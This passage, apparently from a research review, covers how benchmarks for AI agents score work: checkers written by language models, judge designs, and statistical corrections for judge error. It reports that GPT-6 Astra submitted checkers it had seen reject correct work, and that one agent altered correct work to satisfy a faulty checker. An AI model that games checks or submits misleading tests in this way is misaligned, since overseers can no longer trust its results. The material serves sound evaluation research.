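Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In a separate set of 222 checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, 75 rejected every solution, right or wrong. Such a checker lets no errors or attacks through, but it is useless. The averages for this set imply that the other 147 checkers accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones.

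One correct solution per task would therefore be enough to expose the useless checkers. The designer would then have to repair them or drop about a third of the tasks. Dropping them would narrow the benchmark, and would cut some kinds of task more than others. Averaged over the 19 models, the checkers accepted 79% of correct solutions to the function-calling tasks, 40% of correct code fixes and 28% of correct runs in the simulated services.

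### Why checkers reject correct work

Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 overly strict checkers written by GPT-6 Astra and found that each one enforced a rule the task didn't contain. In a task involving a customer's credit card, the checker's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query about past disputes, which all nine correct runs used. Another checker was supposed to count office items in an order, but its keyword list didn't include headphones. A third rejected any code fix that edited a file with a particular name, although the reference solution edited such a file.

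The model had tested its checkers before submitting them. In eight of the 16 cases, it tried only solutions that its own mistaken rule allowed. For example, it tested the checker with the forbidden file name on a fix to a different file, so the test passed. In the other eight, the checker rejected every solution the model meant to be correct, but the model submitted it anyway. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases can't show how common each cause is.

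More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall scores. The model could run code in a task's environment only 20 times, and at high effort it often used those runs to explore. With one set of agent software, the number of tasks on which it used all 20 runs rose from 4 to 77 of 127. Reserving a few runs for testing the finished checker might help, but Yin and colleagues didn't try this.

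The software around the model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy rose from 77% to 83% when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the common software, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 76% to 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The setups also differed in prompts and reasoning settings, and each model wrote only one checker per task in each setup, so small differences mean little.

### Writing a checker without a reference solution

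Veritas tries to improve the software around the model by giving OpenCode, an existing coding agent, three aids for writing checkers. The agent sees the task and the starting environment, but not a reference solution, the official tests or any attempts at the task.

Veritas first gives the agent writing the checker a list of the evidence the checker will receive when it runs. Every check must use something on the list, and the agent must declare any requirement that the evidence can't settle. If the messages of the agent being tested conflict with the database, the checker goes by the database. In one customer-service task, plain OpenCode's checker accepted a run because the conversation included a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. Veritas's checker rejected the run.

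The agent can also search a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, because a task may depend on rules that its instructions leave out. One rule links the number of free bags a passenger gets to their membership level. Without the library, Claude Code's checker rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With Veritas's three aids, Claude Code found the rule and its checker accepted the booking.

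The last aid is a set of nine principles for writing the checker. Under these principles, the agent should judge outcomes instead of methods and make each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong answers. After the agent finishes, a short trial run tests for crashes and, on some benchmarks, for checkers that accept a state known to be wrong. If either problem appears, the agent gets one chance to fix it.

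Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven other agent systems, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. The table shows kappa with the official verdicts, counting a missing verdict as an error:

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the seven | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 (Claude Code) | 0.16 (Gemini CLI) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 (pi) | 0.40 (Gemini CLI) |
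| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 (Codex) | −0.04 (Terminus 2) |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 (OpenCode) | −0.20 (pi) |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative was small. On SWE-bench Verified the lead was 0.03, and two runs of Veritas differed by 0.02. The researchers also developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in this comparison. They added the other two benchmarks after finishing the design, so the leads of 0.08 and 0.07 there are better evidence.

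The advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat each model developer's own agent system on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it lost to Codex on three, and both systems delivered too few checkers to compare on the fourth. The official verdicts also contain errors, though the researchers removed the ones they could find. Three of the researchers also worked on VerifierBench, so the two papers aren't fully independent evidence that models write overly strict checkers.

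Veritas has the same weakness. Its checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. More information can make the problem worse. When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the other two aids, the kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below plain OpenCode's 0.56. The agent had written more checks, which rejected more of the correct runs.

### When the starting state changes

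A benchmark may reuse a task with different starting data to prevent agents from memorizing the answer. A checker that hard-codes details of the original data will then enforce the wrong requirement. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing the data while keeping the instruction and the checker fixed.

One instruction asks an agent to assign a garden plot to Rashida and "keep its initial status". The status was "Active" when the model wrote the checker and "Dormant" in the new data. One checker compared the status before and after the run, so it worked in both cases. Another stored the word "Active", so it rejected runs that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted a run that wrongly made it active.

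Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote two checkers for each of 48 tasks, or 96 per model. On the original data, 89 of Flash's checkers and 83 of Pro's judged every test outcome correctly. After the relevant data changed, 83 of Flash's 89 and 80 of Pro's 83 still did. Changes to unrelated data did not affect the verdicts. The main tests missed some errors, however. One checker passed them all and then accepted a run that had left out a required file. Ning and colleagues found this by replaying a decision that had been correct for the old data.

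They also compared Flash's checkers with Flash as a live judge, which could look up the same data before deciding. For tasks involving collections of items, the researchers made 99 faulty final states. The checkers accepted 3.5% of these and the judge accepted 31.7%. But the checkers accepted only 77.8% of the correct states, compared with the judge's 98.6%. On ordinary endings of agents' runs, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 99%, compared with 92% for the checkers. Both models ran with their reasoning turned off, so a stronger judge might miss fewer faults.

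The median check took 0.6 seconds with a program and 21 seconds with the judge. In the main reuse test, writing a program cost about as much as 12 live judgments for Flash and 10 for Pro, so a program is unlikely to save money on a task the benchmark will score only a few times.

Wrong rejections do further harm if the agent acts on them. In one run, an agent had correctly assigned its work to the current Backend team, but the checker had stored the identity of the old one. The agent was told only that its work wasn't accepted, so it moved two items to the old team, and the checker passed the result. In runs stopped partway through, agents using Pro's checkers as a gate delivered correct work 33 times out of 44, compared with 42 times for agents that were just asked to continue and finish the task.

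### Programs first, then a judge

Combining programs with a judge could offset some of these weaknesses. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine them, based on an audit of four benchmarks for agents that call software tools. Experts reviewed 496 runs and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). The error rates were 10% and 20% on the two benchmarks that rely mainly on programs, and 13% and 31% on the two that rely on judges.

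The programs rejected some correct responses and accepted some incorrect ones. In one task, a user cancelled two flights and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the program checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the request to a human without returning anything. It passed because the expected database was unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing at all gets full marks on 23 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks they examined.

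The judges sometimes gave an agent credit for work it hadn't done, and their standards could change between runs. LiveMCPBench, one of the two judge-based benchmarks, has a model write new criteria every time it scores a task. Over 23 runs of the same agent, the total score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread comes from the agent, which redid the tasks each time.

The proposed design, Tool-Veritas, is a different system from Veritas. Programs check every required change that they can observe, and a judge then assesses qualities such as the clarity of a message. For a task with m program checks, the result amounts to

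pass = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ × j

Each g is 1 if a program finds its requirement met and 0 if not, and j is the judge's verdict on the rest (always 1 if the task doesn't need a judge). A single zero makes the product zero, so if the budget meeting is still on Friday, the run scores 0 even if the invitation is tactful. If the time, attendees and attachment are all correct, the judge reads the invitation and decides whether it is tactful.

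The judge can only turn a pass into a failure, so it can't pass a run that the programs rejected, even if they rejected it by mistake. Each extra stage also adds false rejections. If the programs and the judge each accept 95% of correct runs and make their mistakes independently, about 90% of correct runs will pass both.

Vaghasiya and colleagues tested the design on 70 tasks with six models. It agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), which works out to a kappa of about 0.83. All 19 errors were rejections of runs that the experts had passed. But the experts failed only 55 runs, so the true rate of false acceptance could still be around 5%.

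At least 17 of the 19 errors came from the programs, because the judge overturned only two of the 348 runs that passed them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the judge. Its tasks also differ from those in the audit, so its 95.5% agreement rate can't be compared directly with the other benchmarks' rates.

To reduce false rejections, a designer could have a judge review runs that fail only one program check and flag suspicious failures for a person. The person could then correct the program and rerun it on every agent, so that all face the same standard. The judge would help find valid solutions that the program's author hadn't expected, but it couldn't overrule a program on its own.

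Even the combined design leaves part of the budget-meeting task unmeasured. Without a log, a program can't check whether the agent opened a colleague's calendar, and a judge can check only if the record of the run shows it.

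## Correcting benchmark scores for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and passes 55% of a model's outputs. Collot and colleagues' formula for the observed pass rate, TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), can be solved for the model's true pass rate, p:

p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this case, p is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

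Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's false passes and false fails cancel out when the true pass rate p equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 67% for this judge. Raw scores are too high for models with a lower true pass rate and too low for models with a higher one.

### The uncertainty of a corrected score

The TPR and FPR come from a labelled sample, so they are uncertain too, and dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

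variance of p ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here r is the observed pass rate on n outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs, and people label another 200, of which 100 are correct and 100 are wrong. The raw score is 55%, give or take 3 percentage points, while the corrected score is 50%, give or take 8. Having the judge grade more outputs improves the corrected score's precision only a little, because its margin of error can't fall below 7 points without more labels.

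In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected score is zero, so the bottom of the interval is cut off at zero. For the judge above and a score of 50%, an interval that narrow would take almost 400 labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

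### Sharing one set of error rates across models

Suppose the same judge grades a second model whose true pass rate is also 50%. The judge still accepts 90% of its correct outputs, but this model's mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge accepts 30% of them. The observed score is 60% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). Correcting it with the first model's FPR of 0.2 gives (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 57%.

The second model now seems to be seven points ahead, although the two are equally good. The raw scores were only five points apart, so the correction has made the comparison worse. With the second model's own FPR, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%.

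It is tempting to reuse one set of error rates, because otherwise every new model needs its own labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out the error this causes. If the judge's true rates for the new model differ from the borrowed ones by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, then

error in the corrected score = [p × ΔTPR + (1 − p) × ΔFPR] / (TPR − FPR)

where the bottom line uses the borrowed rates. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.7, or seven points. If the borrowed TPR and FPR were only 0.3 apart, the same mismatch would cause an error of 17 points.

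Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true pass rates differed by five points. When the judge's TPR − FPR was 0.3 on one model's outputs and 0.6 on the other's, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

He also tested the methods on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and the answer key supplied the trusted labels. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for measuring error rates. To imitate a team that has labels only for its current model, he measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

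| Method | Maths (95% interval) | Biology (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, mainly because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, which had the judge decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. If Gemma picked the right letter with insufficient reasoning, the judge could reasonably reject the answer, but the rejection would count as an error. Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty, but the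 interval was too wide to be useful because TPR − FPR was only 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction also put the wrong model ahead when Gemma 4 31B was the judge.

In maths, the evidence that the judge's error rates differed between the models was weaker. TPR − FPR was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. A tester might have thought it safe to use the same rates for both models, but that shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the sample is too small. In the invented example above, labelling 100 wrong outputs per model would leave a margin of error of 12 points on the ten-point difference in FPR, so a tester could easily miss it.

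Raw scores can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' scores by about the same amount, so the raw difference was 2.5 points when the true difference was 2.6.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few trusted labels to correct many verdicts without calculating the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 outputs from one model and passes 55% of them. People and the judge both grade another 200, chosen at random. The judge passes 112 of these (56%) and people pass 102 (51%), so the judge is five points too generous on this sample. Subtracting five points from 55% gives an estimate of 50%:

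estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate, both on labelled outputs)

A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts track the labels. Here the best λ is about 0.7, which gives 51% + 0.7 × (55% − 56%), or 50.3%.

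For this judge and a true pass rate of 50%, the margins of error with 200 labels and a very large number of verdicts would be:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate formula | ±7.0 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |

The error-rate formula does no better here than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, not to estimate the model's pass rate directly. A better judge, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, would reduce the formula's margin to about 3.4 points and make it worth using.

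*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, even the basic prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the estimate from the error-rate formula. It also shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under the paper's assumptions.

These results require the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the same model's outputs. If a tester adds wrong outputs to measure the FPR more precisely, the judge's average error on the sample no longer matches its average error on the benchmark. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the error-rate formula still works in that case, but only if the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. If the added outputs are unusually hard to judge, the formula will be wrong too.

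Prediction-powered inference does not let a team reuse one model's labels for another either. Fiedler shows that reusing them would require setting λ to 1 / (TPR − FPR), which turns PPI++ into the error-rate formula. Sharing labels would then carry the same risk as it does with that formula.

With labels for both models, PPI++ did better than the other corrections on his data. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and estimated Gemma's lead in maths at −0.9 points (−8.4 to +5.9). In biology it favoured the right model, but its estimate of +14.9 points (+5.9 to +23.7) was ten points too high. The estimates with the other judge were similar, but both judges used the same random split of the questions, so the errors aren't independent, and an unlucky split may explain part of them.

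Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which outputs people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which people's earlier choices determine which two models they compare next.

### How many labels a judge can save

In the table above, PPI++ with 200 labels is about as precise as 400 labels without a judge. Often a judge can't reduce the number of labels needed any further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Having the judge grade more outputs doesn't change this limit.

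A model is right when its output is correct, and a judge is right when its verdict on that output matches the trusted label. The theorem applies when verdicts are pass or fail, the labelled outputs are chosen at random, and the correction method uses only the verdicts and labels, without modelling which questions are hard.

The proof has two steps. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels, the first step shows that

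value of one label with the judge's help ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²) ordinary labels

This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of any unbiased estimate. PPI++ reaches the limit as the number of verdicts grows. The second step is to show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, so the judge's verdicts can at most double the effective number of labels.

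Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 outputs right and the judge makes ten mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all ten failures along with ten correct outputs, so ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead misses five failures and rejects five correct outputs, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25. The judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time in both cases, so its agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels it can save.

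Savings in practice were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 on MMLU, grading each model's answers against another's. With the judge's help, each label was worth less than two labels alone, and often much less, unless a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. In the earlier studies of prediction-powered inference that they examined, the judge rarely added more than 50% to the value of the labels.

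A judge can be especially misleading when a new model is better than it on every kind of question. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a tester uses its answers as the key. Model X gets the same 80 right and five more, while model Y gets the same 80 right and ten more. X matches the judge on 95 questions, because they share 15 wrong answers. Y matches it on only 90, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues show that in this situation, even the best correction makes each ground-truth label worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

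The limit of two no longer applies if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the limit rises to four. The judge can be more accurate than the model when the model is weak or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A reference answer or extra evidence can also make the judge accurate enough, even on a task it couldn't do itself.

A judge that is more accurate than the model it evaluates doesn't guarantee large savings in human labelling. In the running example, the judge makes 15 mistakes per 100 outputs and the model makes 50, but the judge's verdicts make each human label only as informative as about two labels without them. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier was right far more often than Fara-7B on the 106 labelled runs from Online-Mind2Web. At the error rates they measured there, its verdicts would make each label as informative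 as about 1.5. So even with a good verifier, people may still have to do most of the labelling for a benchmark of difficult agent tasks.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

With few labels, the estimated TPR and FPR can be far from their true values. To reduce this problem, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict both rates to a plausible range, then find the pass rate, TPR and FPR that together best fit all the labels and verdicts.

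The bounds could come from earlier tests of the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the same labelled sample. For example, if people label 40 wrong outputs and the judge rejects 32 of them, the method restricts the judge's true rejection rate to roughly 71% to 86%. This is a 75% credible interval, meaning that the rate has a 75% probability of lying inside it, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. More labels make the range narrower. (The paper treats a failure as the positive case, so its TPR is the share of wrong outputs the judge rejects.)

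Restricting the rates makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. If a tester fixed the rates at slightly wrong values, the random error would shrink as the sample grew, but the bias would remain. Restricting the rates can still give a more accurate estimate when there are few labels, but the unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate as labels are added. When failures are rare, the most important rate to know is how often the judge rejects correct outputs, because nearly every output is correct and a small error in that rate affects them all.

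Shen and colleagues tested the method on a toxic-comment classifier and on unsafe responses from a language model. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

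The theory covers only fixed error rates, not ranges calculated from the same labels, so the evidence for the practical method comes from experiments. Bounds from earlier tests would add new information, but if the judge makes different mistakes on the new model, they would bring back the problem that Fiedler found.

### Ranking models without trusted labels

A benchmark may be used only to rank models. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are enough for this, without any trusted labels, if the judge's error rates are the same for every model and its TPR is higher than its FPR. The observed pass rate then rises with the true one, so the ranking is right even though the scores are wrong. This result assumes an unlimited number of tasks, so sampling error can still change the ranking on a real benchmark.

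With three or more grades, the order can depend on the kinds of mistake the judge makes. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models, and a partly correct answer earns half a point:

| | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, the judge's grades | 40 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Model B, the judge's grades | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Model A, if the judge overrates a fifth of partly correct answers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
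| Model B, if the judge overrates a fifth of partly correct answers | 20 | 75 | 5 | 42.5 |

B is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but A is better if the judge gives full marks to one in five partly correct answers. The judge treats both models alike in each case, and its grades alone can't show which case applies.

Vossler and colleagues use a Bayesian model. It starts with a range of plausible error rates for the judge, updates them using the grades, and returns a probability for each possible rank. A tester can also let the error rates vary between the models being graded and see whether the ranking changes.

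They compared this with bootstrapping, which recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the questions but treats the judge's grades as correct. On GPQA, with 19 models and two small judges, the Bayesian ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for the bootstrap. Its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for the bootstrap's. On MMLU-Pro, the bootstrap's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.834 compared with 0.822 for the main Bayesian version.

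On Omni-MATH, a set of maths problems with three grades, the Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time. This rose to 90% when the Bayesian model allowed large differences in how the judge treated each system. The ranks treated as true came from judges with reference answers, so those ranks may contain errors too.

The method helps find rankings that depend heavily on assumptions about the judge, but it can't replace trusted labels. Fiedler's biology results show that even pass-or-fail verdicts can reverse the order of models when the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

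### What a benchmark report should state

A report should name the exact version of the judge and give its prompt, settings and number of runs per output. It should also list the judge's inputs, such as the final answer, screenshots or a reference answer. Error rates measured with one version or set of inputs may not hold for another.

For each model, readers need the number of trusted labels, both error rates, and the raw and corrected scores, all with intervals. This is how the two invented models would look if people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs from each and the designers used PPI++:

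| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded by the judge alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Outputs labelled by people | 200 | 200 |
| TPR | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) |
| FPR | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.29) | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.40) |
| Raw pass rate | 55% (54% to 56%) | 60% (59% to 61%) |
| Corrected pass rate | 50% (45% to 55%) | 50% (44% to 56%) |

The second model appears clearly ahead on the raw scores because their intervals reflect only the number of outputs and leave out the judge's mistakes. The corrected scores show no difference. If both models did the same tasks, the report should also give an interval for the difference between them, calculated task by task. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of randomness each interval includes, and making weaker claims when TPR − FPR is low or varies between models.

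*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows much of this advice. It uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism, and reports raw and corrected rates side by side. The judge recognised 87.1% of matching criticisms and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others. Correcting for these errors lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%. The correction matters most for pairs that include a human reviewer, because their raw rates were around 5% to 8%. Separate error rates for human and AI reviews would show whether the judge is equally accurate on both.
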